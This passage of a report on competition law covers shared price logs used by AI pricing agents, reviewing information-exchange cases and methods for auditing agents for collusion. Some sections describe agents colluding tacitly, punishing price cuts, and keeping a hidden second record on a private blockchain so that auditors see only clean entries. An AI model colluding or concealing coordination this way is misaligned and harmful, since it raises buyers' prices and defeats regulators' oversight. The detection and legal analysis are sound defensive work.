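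A log can break EU law even if it contains no prices. The first important case on information exchange without a cartel involved eight tractor makers with about 88 per cent of the UK market, which used official registration records to track each other's sales by model and district. The European Commission banned the system in 1992, and the EU's Court of Justice dismissed an appeal by one of the makers, John Deere, in 1998. The judges accepted that in such a concentrated market, the detailed sales figures reduced the uncertainty that keeps firms competing.

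*T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) concerned a single meeting at which five Dutch mobile operators discussed cutting the commission they paid to dealers. The Court held that one meeting can be enough for a concerted practice. It also confirmed that a firm which receives a competitor's information and stays in the market is presumed to use it, unless it proves otherwise.

In 2019 Portugal's competition authority fined 14 banks a total of €225 million for exchanging information about their lending, including the margins they planned to charge. It did not allege that they had fixed prices. The Court of Justice confirmed in July 2024 that such an exchange can be a restriction by object if it removes uncertainty about what competitors will do. The authority must still consider the content of the exchange and the market around it, but it does not have to show that borrowers paid more.

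The price log contains records of past sales, not plans, but sharing it may still break competition law. The European Union's 2026 submission to the OECD cites cases in which exchanges of current prices were restrictions by object. Yesterday's price is often still today's, especially if a shop has a standing contract. The delivery firms could therefore face fines even if no shop had paid more.

The firms could try to defend the log by proving that it makes the market more efficient, that customers gain more than they lose, that a less restrictive log would not be enough, and that enough competition remains. According to the submission, restrictions by object rarely pass these tests. Sharing named prices would be particularly hard to justify because the firms can coordinate their deliveries without them.

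### How old a record must be in Europe

The Commission's *Horizontal Guidelines*, which explain how it applies Article 101 to cooperation between competitors, used to presume that individual firms' data were historical after a year. The 2023 version has no fixed limit. Data may count as historical if their age is several times the usual length of a contract or the usual interval between price changes. If the delivery firms renegotiate with shops every three months, their prices might have to be nine months or a year old to qualify. If their agents set new prices every hour, log entries from last week might seem old enough.

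An approver should be careful with this reasoning. Last week's price may not help a firm much in predicting what a rival will charge tomorrow, but it can still prove that the rival cheated, and the firm can then punish it. Patient sellers can sustain a cartel even if that proof arrives late.

The Commission and the OECD note also differ on markets that are already transparent. According to the OECD note, an exchange is more dangerous in an opaque market, whereas in the EU submission the Commission is more concerned about exchanges that reduce uncertainty further when little is left. Firms in Europe therefore cannot count on the defence that their rivals could already see most of the information.

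### When a log of reliability is easier to defend

EU law is more favourable to records that help firms avoid bad customers or fraud. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the Court of Justice considered a register through which Spanish lenders shared borrowers' credit histories. It held that such a register does not normally restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders cannot identify each other, and all can use it on equal terms. The Commission similarly recognises in its guidelines that online marketplaces may protect consumers by telling each other about sellers of counterfeit goods.

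The safer delivery log has some of the same benefits, but it would not meet all the conditions in *Asnef-Equifax*, because the market has only four firms and the log names each one when it reports reliability. Anyone defending the log would have to argue that its wide bands reveal little and that the firms need to know whom to trust with a parcel.

Closing the log to outsiders creates a different legal risk. The EU submission cites a 2022 decision on a database that Irish car insurers used to detect fraudulent claims. The participating insurers held 98 per cent of the market, so an insurer without access could be at a serious disadvantage. If a fifth delivery firm enters the city, the other four should let it join the reliability log on the same terms.

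A legal duty to share information can protect a log, but only for the information the duty covers. If a regulator requires firms to publish totals and they choose to exchange individual figures, Article 101 still applies to the extra detail. Firms cannot defend the exchange on the ground that a public body encouraged it.

### When an authority must prove the effect

Norway's competition authority set out to prove an effect, which is harder. From 2011 to 2018, the three largest grocery chains let each other's "price hunters" collect prices in their shops several times a day. Any customer could see these prices, but the authority found that the arrangement weakened competition because rivals could match a price cut within hours. The fines totalled about €450 million, according to summaries of national submissions to the OECD. An appeals tribunal unanimously upheld the decision in August 2025.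 The chains then took the case to the courts, and a hearing is due in autumn 2026.

The owners of agents that log public prices for each other could face a similar case. Each owner may be free to use software to monitor prices on its rivals' websites, but an agreement to make that monitoring easier or faster could still be unlawful.

Spain's authority was less successful. In 2019 it found that three cigarette makers had broken the law by getting daily figures on each other's sales through a wholesaler. A court annulled the decision in 2025 because the authority had not shown what would have happened without the exchange. Some of the alleged effects had continued after access to the data stopped, and others appeared only in 2008, although the exchange had begun in the late 1990s.

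A Hungarian case about a database of bank information failed for a similar reason. The information resembled that in the Portuguese case, but the Hungarian authority had tried to prove an effect on competition, which the Portuguese authority had not needed to do. The choice of legal route can therefore decide the outcome. Prices recorded before the log opened would be useful evidence on either route.

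### New laws in Korea and Mexico

In 2015 Korea's Supreme Court held that the competition authority could not infer a cartel among noodle makers just because they had exchanged information, and that it also had to prove a separate agreement. Korea then passed an amendment in 2020 that made an agreement to exchange information a possible offence in itself.

The authority first used the new rule against four large banks. They had shared the percentages of a property's value that they were willing to lend, and each had then kept its own percentages close to the others' average. The authority fined them a total of about 270 billion won. The banks have appealed, so the courts have yet to decide how broadly the amendment applies.

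Under this rule, the delivery firms' decision to share prices could be the agreement the authority needs. The banks' conduct suggests that the authority would next look for evidence that the agents used the entries to keep their prices close together.

Mexico added information exchange to its law on cartels in 2025. Before that, the law covered an exchange only if its object or effect was one of the traditional offences, such as fixing prices or rigging bids. Mexico's competition authority had not applied the new rule by May 2026, so it is hard to say how the authority would treat the price log. An approver should regard the log as risky in Mexico even if the firms have no agreement on prices.

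### The proposed Agri Stats settlement

The most detailed official guidance on redesigning a shared record comes from the American meat industry. For decades, Agri Stats collected data directly from meat processors' accounts and sent the processors detailed reports on prices, costs and output. The Justice Department and six states accused Agri Stats of weakening competition in chicken, pork and turkey.

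The Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), which reprints the complaint and the proposed settlement, describes a system with many of the features that make a log useful to a cartel. Agri Stats audited the data, so no processor could easily hide a price cut. Processors had to supply complete data to receive reports, and the weekly chicken report appeared within days. Agri Stats refused to sell its reports to restaurants and other buyers. It also advised competing processors, and one pork executive summed up its advice as "Just raise your price."

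Agri Stats argued that the government had no statistical evidence of higher prices or lower output across the market. It compared its reports to ordinary benchmarking, in which firms measure their performance against an industry average. In February 2026, a judge refused to decide the case without a trial. The two sides announced a settlement on 7 May, shortly before the trial was due to begin. The settlement is not an admission of guilt. The table compares the settlement's main terms with the price log.

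| Subject | What Agri Stats would have to do | The delivery firms' price log |
|---|---|---|
| Sales prices | Stop its sales reports and publish no sales prices, even as averages | Records every price |
| Age | Use data at least 45 days old on average, and wait at least 90 days after a decision about production | Shows entries the next morning |
| Individual data | Publish no single processor's or plant's figures, even without a name | Names the firm and the customer |
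| Comparisons | Publish no rankings, but tell each processor which quarter of the range it falls into | Lets each agent rank all four firms |
| Participants | Reveal neither who contributed nor how many did | Identifies all of them |
| Access | Sell most reports to anyone in the United States on equal terms | Excludes the shops |
| Oversight | Train staff and accept an outside monitor for up to seven years | Has none |

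The age limit applies by month, so February's figures could not appear before 1 April, when they would be 32 to 59 days old. This delay makes it harder for processors to respond to each other's latest decisions, but would not by itself stop a patient cartel.

Other terms limit how much a combined figure can reveal. In a report covering at least half of a market, each average or total must include at least three processors, and no processor may account for more than 70 per cent of the data. Agri Stats could divide plants into quartiles on a given measure and publish the average for each quartile, as long as each included at least three plants.

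The ban on prices has exceptions. Agri Stats could still use sales data to calculate profits for some reports, subject to the other limits. Its subsidiary Express Markets could also continue to publish national chicken prices. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Agri Stats to End Exchange of Competitively Sensitive Information* says these price reports are less detailed and anyone can buy them. Unless the government approved an exception, Express Markets could add a product only after showing that at least five processors make it, none accounts for more than half of sales, and three meat buyers have asked for it. It could not compare a processor's own prices with the averages, because that would show the processor where it could charge more.

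Buyers would pay no more for a report than the average price charged to a processor with one plant, and they would not have to contribute data. They could therefore bring the same figures to a negotiation as processors do. Access would not be quite equal, because Agri Stats could reserve some measures of animal performance for the processors that supply that data.

*Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case*, by the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against monopolies, calls the terms too weak. It objects that Agri Stats could keep sending consultants to competing processors. It also says that sales reports could continue, but the proposed text ends the existing ones and leaves only the exceptions above.

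The public had 60 days from June 2026 to comment on the settlement, after which the court could approve it. Until it does, the terms are only a proposal, so an approver should check the court record before relying on them. Vickers (2026), in *US judge approves Agri Stats settlement, finds value in behavioral changes*, reports that on 1 September a judge approved a different settlement, between Agri Stats and people who had bought chicken. Agri Stats will pay them nothing but has agreed to change how it operates.

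Even the safer delivery log would break some of these terms. Its reliability ratings are old enough, at about ten weeks on average, but they name individual firms. Its warnings about addresses are too recent, because they appear within an hour. This does not make the design unlawful, because the settlement would bind only Agri Stats and addresses a system for sharing prices and production data. But the delivery firms would need a good explanation for departing from the settlement's terms on these points.

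### RealPage and the new state laws

Agri Stats sent its reports to people, but RealPage's software uses landlords' data to recommend rents. RealPage agreed to settle with the Justice Department in November 2025, after the department had settled with some of the landlords that used the software.

Under the proposed terms, the software could no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old and did not come from current leases. It would also have to limit how local some of its models are, remove features that discourage landlords from lowering rents or making their own decisions, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

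An agent that checks the latest log entries before it names a price is using its rivals' data in the way the settlement forbids. Training the agent on entries more than a year old would be closer to what the settlement allows, though it might still learn from those entries to punish price cuts.

The settlement was still awaiting the court's approval in May 2026. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that RealPage has argued the settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over, and that a group of states has asked the court to reject this argument. A company that settles with the federal government may therefore still face claims from states.

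States have also passed their own laws. A California law in force since January 2026 covers "common pricing algorithms", meaning methods that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. It bans using them as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans anyone who uses or supplies one from coercing others to accept its recommendations. It also makes it easier to sue, because the plaintiff no longer has to present facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

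A log that only stores entries may not be a pricing algorithm under this law, but the whole system might be one if all four delivery firms' agents run the same vendor's software and use the entries to set prices.

New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only rented homes but is stricter. It targets software that collects information from several landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord that knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations can be treated as having agreed not to compete. The ban also covers public data, so making a log public would not be enough to avoid it.

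### Whether an agent can agree by reading

None of these laws clearly settles what happens when an agent reads a log and raises its price without instruction from its owner. The nearest European precedent is *Eturas* (2016), a case about an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. The system's operator sent them a message that it would cap discounts at 3 per cent, then changed the software to apply the cap. The Court of Justice held that agencies which knew about the message and did not object could be presumed to have taken part in collusion, but that the cap in the software was not enough to prove they knew.

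If liability depends on a person at the firm knowing about the message, an owner might argue that only its agent had read the log. This defence is weak under the Commission's guidelines, which treat a pricing algorithm as under the firm's control, like an employee or a consultant. A firm therefore cannot escape liability for illegal pricing by blaming its software. But *Eturas* was about messages to people, and courts may still have to decide whether a firm counts as knowing something that only its agent has read.

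A firm can normally rebut the presumption that it uses the information it receives if it tells the other participants that it does not want the information, or reports the exchange to the authorities. Quietly telling an agent to ignore the price log would probably not be enough, so the owner should object in writing and cut off the agent's access.

Under American law, the question is whether the firms acted together. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had bought the same pricing software. The claim did not depend on the hotels pooling confidential data, and the court held that their separate decisions to buy the software did not restrain trade. The price log is different because each firm supplies its own prices and gets its rivals' prices in return. The Justice Department considers the expectation of that exchange enough to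 show that the firms acted together.

The answer is less clear if the owners never set up the exchange. If each agent independently starts reading a public blockchain that records its rivals' sales, this looks more like watching competitors than making an agreement with them. If the agents then arrange among themselves to add missing details, a court might attribute the arrangement to the owners. But it would have to apply rules about human employees to software that nobody had told to make a deal.

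### Who could be liable

The owners of the agents are the most likely defendants. In Europe, a firm that gives sensitive information to a third party can be liable if it intended competitors to receive it, or if it could reasonably have foreseen this and accepted the risk. A firm that writes to a log knowing that its rivals can read it easily meets this test. It is less likely to be liable if it gave the data to a confidential record-keeper that secretly passed the data on, and it had no reason to expect this.

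The record-keeper can be liable even if it sells nothing in the market. EU law holds it liable if it meant to help the competitors and either knew what they were doing or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk. On this basis, the consulting firm AC-Treuhand shared responsibility for other companies' cartels. Agri Stats, which did not sell meat, was likewise the defendant in the federal case.

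Developers of the agents may be liable too. The OECD note reports that authorities consider both users and designers responsible if they foresee that a tool will coordinate prices. Authorities look for coordination through shared data and shared code, so giving every firm the same agent can add to the risk the log already creates.

If a forced-deviation test shows that an agent uses the log to punish price cuts, an owner that deploys the agent anyway will find it hard to claim that it did not foresee any resulting collusion. Skipping the test is a poor way around this problem, because the risk may have been foreseeable without it. The owner should keep the test results and a record of what it changed in response.

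### The case for clearer rules

Businesses complain that this creates too much uncertainty. BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, argues that firms need to share information to forecast demand, manage risk and develop new products. It says authorities have abandoned clear safe harbours just as software has multiplied the ways information can spread, so even well-meaning firms may break the law. It wants authorities to judge most exchanges by their effects, reserve automatic condemnation for clearly harmful conduct, and offer workable safe harbours.

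The OECD note gives several reasons for a stricter approach. The usual benefits of sharing information rarely require recent or future data about individual firms. Requiring detailed proof of harm in every case could let damaging exchanges continue, particularly if the data pass through an intermediary or look anonymous. Fixed limits can also become outdated as software gets better at drawing conclusions from old or combined data.

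The rise in Danish concrete prices when published figures were about three months old supports the authorities' decision to drop the three-month rule. But businesses are right that it is hard to predict how the present rules will be applied. Hungary and Portugal, for example, reached opposite results over similar information about banks. A safe harbour could instead depend on how much a log improves rivals' estimates of each other's prices and sales, which a firm can measure before the log opens.

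Until authorities offer something like this, firms can ask for advice on a particular design. Japan's authority answers questions about conduct companies are planning, and the US Justice Department can state whether it currently intends to challenge a proposal. The delivery firms should send the authority the full list of the log's fields, delays and readers, because advice on a general description would not protect them if the log revealed more than the description said.

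## Using the log to detect collusion

A log that shows agents when a rival has cut its price can also show an authority what each agent charged and how the others responded. If the record is permanent and verified, a cartel cannot destroy it or easily dispute it. Defenders of an open log can therefore argue that it deters collusion, even though it also makes collusion easier.

### What a log preserves and what it hides

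Catalini and Tucker (2018), in *Antitrust and Costless Verification*, give this argument some support. A blockchain shared by several banks can give each bank a copy of an accurate history of every change, which may make it easier for an authority to obtain evidence. But they also describe ways the evidence could disappear. Investigators can't read encrypted entries if the members have destroyed the keys. On a private blockchain, the members who control the updates could agree to rewrite the log before anyone asks for it.

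A log's designers can guard against both by publishing the log's final hash elsewhere, which exposes any rewriting, and by giving an auditor a copy of the keys.

Schrepel is more pessimistic. On a blockchain, members of a cartel see more of each other's conduct (a "visibility effect"), while outsiders see less of the cartel (an "opacity effect"). Users appear under pseudonyms, and a payment does not reveal its purpose. Smart contracts replace some of the memos and meetings that investigators could otherwise find, and a private blockchain can be kept secret. Schrepel expects that members who fear detection less will raise prices further, and that fewer of them will confess in return for a lighter penalty.

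Buyers pay the higher price, so a cartel's effects remain visible outside the blockchain. According to Schrepel, investigators can start from suspicious conduct in the market and trace it to proof on the blockchain, but they cannot start from the blockchain and trace its records to conduct in the market. Pseudonyms cause much of this difficulty, and a log for business agents need not allow them. If each agent signs its entries with a key registered to its owner, investigators know whose prices they are reading.

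### Screening prices

An authority that has only price data can run a screen, a statistical check for patterns that are more common in cartels than in competitive markets. One pattern is unusually steady prices, because a cartel holding an agreed price may not pass on small changes in cost. Another is unusually small differences between sellers' prices, like those that appeared around Aarhus after Denmark published the prices of concrete.

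Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues studied prices before and after a bid-rigging cartel collapsed. The average price fell by 16 per cent, while the standard deviation, a measure of how much prices vary, more than tripled. They then looked for groups of petrol stations with unusually steady prices around Louisville, in the United States, between 1996 and 2002, and found none.

A single collapsed cartel cannot show how often such a screen is right. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) says that the success of screening is hard to estimate because authorities rarely publish their methods or results. It adds that screens seldom provide enough proof for a conviction, so authorities mostly use them to decide what to investigate.

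Innocent sellers can easily fail a screen. Their prices may move together because they buy from the same supplier, or stay steady because their costs do. Competition Policy International's *Developments in Cartel Screening* notes that similar prices may also result from coincidence or lawful tacit collusion. AI agents may also set similar prices because they all copy a reference price from their instructions, as most of Tran and Yu's small models did.

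Even a fairly accurate screen produces many false alarms if cartels are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 markets contain a cartel, and a screen flags 80 per cent of those markets and 10 per cent of the competitive ones. It flags 40 cartels and 95 competitive markets, so only 30 per cent of its alarms are correct. *The value of screening tools in cartel cases* (Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues, 2025) shows that combining several screens can reduce false alarms. If a second screen is equally accurate and makes its errors independently, both screens will flag about 32 of the cartels and 10 of the competitive markets. If the authority counts only these as alarms, about three-quarters are correct, but it misses eight more cartels than with one screen. Two screens that use the same prices will often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller in practice.

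Cartels can also change their behaviour to pass a screen. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) found that nearly equal bids were suspiciously rare in Japanese public auctions. It suggests that cartels may have spaced out their bids because authorities look for close ones.

A badly chosen screen can strengthen a cartel. Suppose two contractors with no costs bid for a contract worth up to $100,000 in each period, and both have a discount factor δ of 0.4. If they collude and each wins half the time, each expects a total of $50,000/(1 − 0.4), or about $83,000. Either could earn almost $100,000 by undercutting the other once, so they cannot sustain collusion.

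Suppose an authority announces that it will investigate both bidders if the winning bid changes sharply. If one bidder undercuts, the other will respond with very low bids, which will trigger the investigation. If the expected fine is large enough, neither undercuts, because the investigation provides the punishment that the cartel lacked.

Ortner and colleagues recommend "safe" tests, which a competitive firm almost always passes no matter how its rivals behave. Cartel members therefore cannot use the authority's fine for failing the test to threaten a firm that leaves and starts competing. Ortner and colleagues prove that safe tests do not significantly increase the ways firms can collude, and show that such a test can make some cartels collapse.

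### Testing whether an agent gave up profit

If the log also records sales, an authority can check whether an agent could have earned more by using a different pricing rule. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test based on calibrated regret, the average profit per period that a seller gave up by not using the best such rule. Each rule replaces every price the seller charged with another price, or leaves it unchanged:

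regret = the largest average, over all such rules σ, of (σ(p) − c) × x(σ(p)) − (p − c) × x(p).

Here p is the price charged in a period, c is the unit cost, and x gives the sales at each price in that period. The calculation holds rivals' prices fixed, so it ignores the punishment that deters a cartel member from cutting its price. The profit the member gives up by keeping its price high therefore counts as regret.

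This example uses the demand model from the paper. Two sellers face 800 buyers, whose valuations of each seller's product are spread evenly between $0 and $100. Each buyer chooses the better deal, or buys nothing if both prices are too high. The first seller has a cost of $10 a unit and charges $60, while its rival charges $65.

| First seller's price | Units sold | Profit if a unit costs $10 | Profit if a unit costs $30 |
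|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 351 | $14,040 | $7,020 |
| $55 | 311 | $13,995 | $7,775 |
| $60 | 271 | $13,550 | $8,130 |
| $65 | 231 | $12,705 | $8,085 |

If prices can change only in steps of $5, the seller would have earned the most at $50. Its regret is $14,040 − $13,550 = $490, or about 61 cents per buyer. However, if each unit cost $30, the best price would have been $60 and the regret would have been zero. The test uses the possible cost that gives the lowest regret, so an authority that knows only that the cost lies between $10 and $30 has to pass this seller.

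*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) reports the same problem in a simulation. Two Q-learning programs with costs of $10 and $20 mostly settled at prices of $60 and $65, above the highest competitive prices of $50 and $55. Over a million periods of data, the first program's estimated regret was about $1.20 per buyer using its true cost of $10, and 30 cents using an assumed cost of $30. With a pass mark of 60 cents, the program would fail if the authority knew its true cost and pass if the authority considered $30 plausible. The paper suggests requiring pricing software from outside vendors to log the cost its user enters. Only the auditor should see that entry, because rivals could use it to coordinate prices.

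The test compares pricing rules as well as single prices, because a seller may know something about its buyers. In another example from the 2024 paper, a seller can recognise buyers who value both products at $50 or less. It charges them $30 and charges everyone else $66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned more, so a test that compared only single prices would not flag the seller. But charging the other buyers $60 would have raised its profit from them by about 8 per cent, and the regret test detects this.

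#### What the test needs and whom it wrongly flags

The authority needs each agent's prices and sales, and the probability with which it chose each price. The original test also requires the agent to try every price occasionally, because otherwise nobody knows how much it would have sold at the prices it never tried. The 2025 version drops this requirement but makes the least favourable assumption about untried prices. If a shop has always charged $60, the test assumes that all 800 buyers would have bought at $55, so the shop fails. An honest shop with a steady price would therefore have to try other prices to pass.

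An authority can choose how often the test may be wrong, but a low error rate requires a great deal of data. The number of periods that guarantees an error rate of at most α is

2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × P/r)² × (1/m + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price, r is the regret the authority will tolerate, and m is the smallest probability with which the agent tries any price. With five prices, each tried at least a tenth of the time, a tolerated regret of 1 per cent of the highest price, and an error rate of 5 per cent, this is about 418 million periods. An agent that set a price every minute would need almost 800 years. The formula gives a number that is always enough, and less data may do in practice. But the test fails sellers when the data are too thin, so it is unsuitable for markets with infrequent sales.

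Sellers that are bad at pricing also fail the test. Hartline and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that this matters little, because good pricing algorithms are readily available and a firm has no sound reason to use a bad one. This argument is less convincing for language models. The untrained copies of Qwen3-0.6B that charged $8.60 would have had high regret, although neither punished the other's price cuts.

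A price leader can also fail the test. In the earlier example of two petrol stations, the station that moved first charged 12 cents above cost, expecting its rival to follow with 10. It earned an average of 4.5 cents per driver in the market. If the rival's price had been fixed at 10 cents above cost, the leader would have earned about 5.1 cents by charging 9 cents above cost. The difference would count as regret under the test, although the leader correctly anticipated its rival's response and nobody threatened punishment.

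The test can also miss coordination. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that bidders can hurt a seller by bidding high and low at the same times, even if each bidder's bids look competitive on their own. Two agents built on the same language model can have slightly correlated bids without any plan, so a test that compares their bids may flag innocent firms.

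### Mapping how agents would respond

Prices and sales show only what happened, so an authority needs access to the agents themselves to learn how they would respond to price cuts that nobody has made. The forced-deviation test tries selected cuts in a copy of the market. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) instead maps the agents' responses to every possible combination of recent prices.

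The authority queries each agent for the price it would charge next after each combination of prices. It draws every combination as a point, with an arrow to the combination that would follow. If the agents' rules are fixed and involve no random choices, the arrows from any point eventually lead to a single combination that repeats forever or to a repeating cycle of several.

Suppose two sellers can each charge a low, middle or high price, which gives nine combinations. If they compete, all nine may lead directly to the pair of low prices. If they collude at the high price, any departure may lead first to the pair of low prices, as punishment, and then back to high prices. In one such case, seven combinations lead to the pair of low prices, and only that pair and the pair of high prices lead directly to high prices. To detect this pattern, the method tests whether many combinations lead through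 the same intermediate pair and few lead directly to the final one.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn applied the method to 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 possible prices each. They compared each sign with how much of the possible gain from collusion the programs captured. The correlation was 0.67 for routes through a single point and −0.67 for arrows leading straight to the outcome (1 or −1 would be a perfect correlation). Each sign therefore accounted for less than half the variation in profit. Pairing programs that had not trained together usually ended the collusion, but the results were similar.

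The authority can use the map without knowing costs or demand, or seeing the agents' code or training data. But the study gives no cutoff above which an agent counts as colluding. Many routes may pass through one point without collusion, because of a limit on how the business operates or because the program learned an arbitrary response to prices it had rarely seen. The method also misses cartels that punish by competing forever, since the agents never return to the high price. Of the 28 theoretical cases that the method classed as competitive in the three-price market, 27 contained a high price protected by this kind of threat.

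Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested only pairs of programs that had stopped learning. With 15 possible prices, mapping the programs' behaviour takes 225 questions for two sellers that remember one period, 50,625 for four such sellers, and about 2.6 billion for four that remember two periods. Language models would be even harder to map, because they can make random choices and base their prices on their own notes. The authority would also have to confirm that the agent it questions is the one in the market. A log could help if it recorded a hash of each version of an agent when its owner deployed it.

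### Whether the log would deter a cartel

The log can deter collusion only if an authority can read it, someone examines it, the conduct is unlawful, and the agents cannot keep the incriminating part in a separate record. Because the deterrent depends on all four conditions, a low chance of meeting any one of them can remove most of it.

Each headphone shop gains $1,250 a week from collusion, or $65,000 a year. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the authority can read the log, a 20 per cent chance that someone then examines it, a 25 per cent chance that the conduct is unlawful, and a 50 per cent chance that the log contains the proof. The chance of a fine is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 2.25 per cent a year. The fine would have to be about $2.9 million to cancel the expected gain. This figure would fall only to $2.6 million if the log were certain to be readable, but to about $720,000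 if the conduct were certain to be unlawful.

Competition authorities differ in whether they screen data for signs of collusion. The OECD reports that 15 of 27 authorities in a 2016 survey did some screening. Brazil's authority uses a tool called Cérebro to search public procurement data for suspicious bids, and opened its first investigation based on the tool's findings in 2018. Poor data are one of the main obstacles to wider screening, so a complete and verified log would make screening easier, though it would not guarantee that authorities did it. Danish concrete prices rose even though the authority collected them itself.

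The hardest condition to meet is that the conduct must be unlawful, because tacit collusion is often lawful. Hartline and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper that this is partly because judges cannot easily order a firm to ignore its rivals' likely reactions when it sets prices. Even if an authority could prove from the log that agents punish each other's price cuts, it might have no case unless the owners' decision to share the log counts as an agreement. Agents that collude tacitly therefore have little reason to hide their prices.

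Cartels that break the law have something to hide, so their agents could enter accurate prices in the official log but arrange those prices on a private blockchain. An authority that looked only at the official log would see the same entries as for a tacit cartel. It would need another reason, such as a failed screen or a complaint, to search for the second record.

Hartline and colleagues suggest getting round the legal gap by requiring pricing algorithms to keep passing the regret test. An authority would then have to show that an agent had failed the test, but would not have to prove an agreement. False alarms would matter much more under such a rule, because a shop with a steady price could be breaking the law.

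The log's operator can act without a new law by making tests a condition of access. If an agent fails the regret test, the operator could run a forced-deviation test and suspend the agent only if it punishes price cuts. The second test would distinguish agents that price badly from agents that enforce collusion. If the operator suspended an agent by mistake, the owner would lose access to the log rather than pay a fine.

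An auditor can run the screens and the regret test even if competitors cannot read each other's entries in the log, and the evidence is just as permanent. Better evidence is therefore a good reason to keep a log and give an auditor access, but it does not justify opening the log to competitors.
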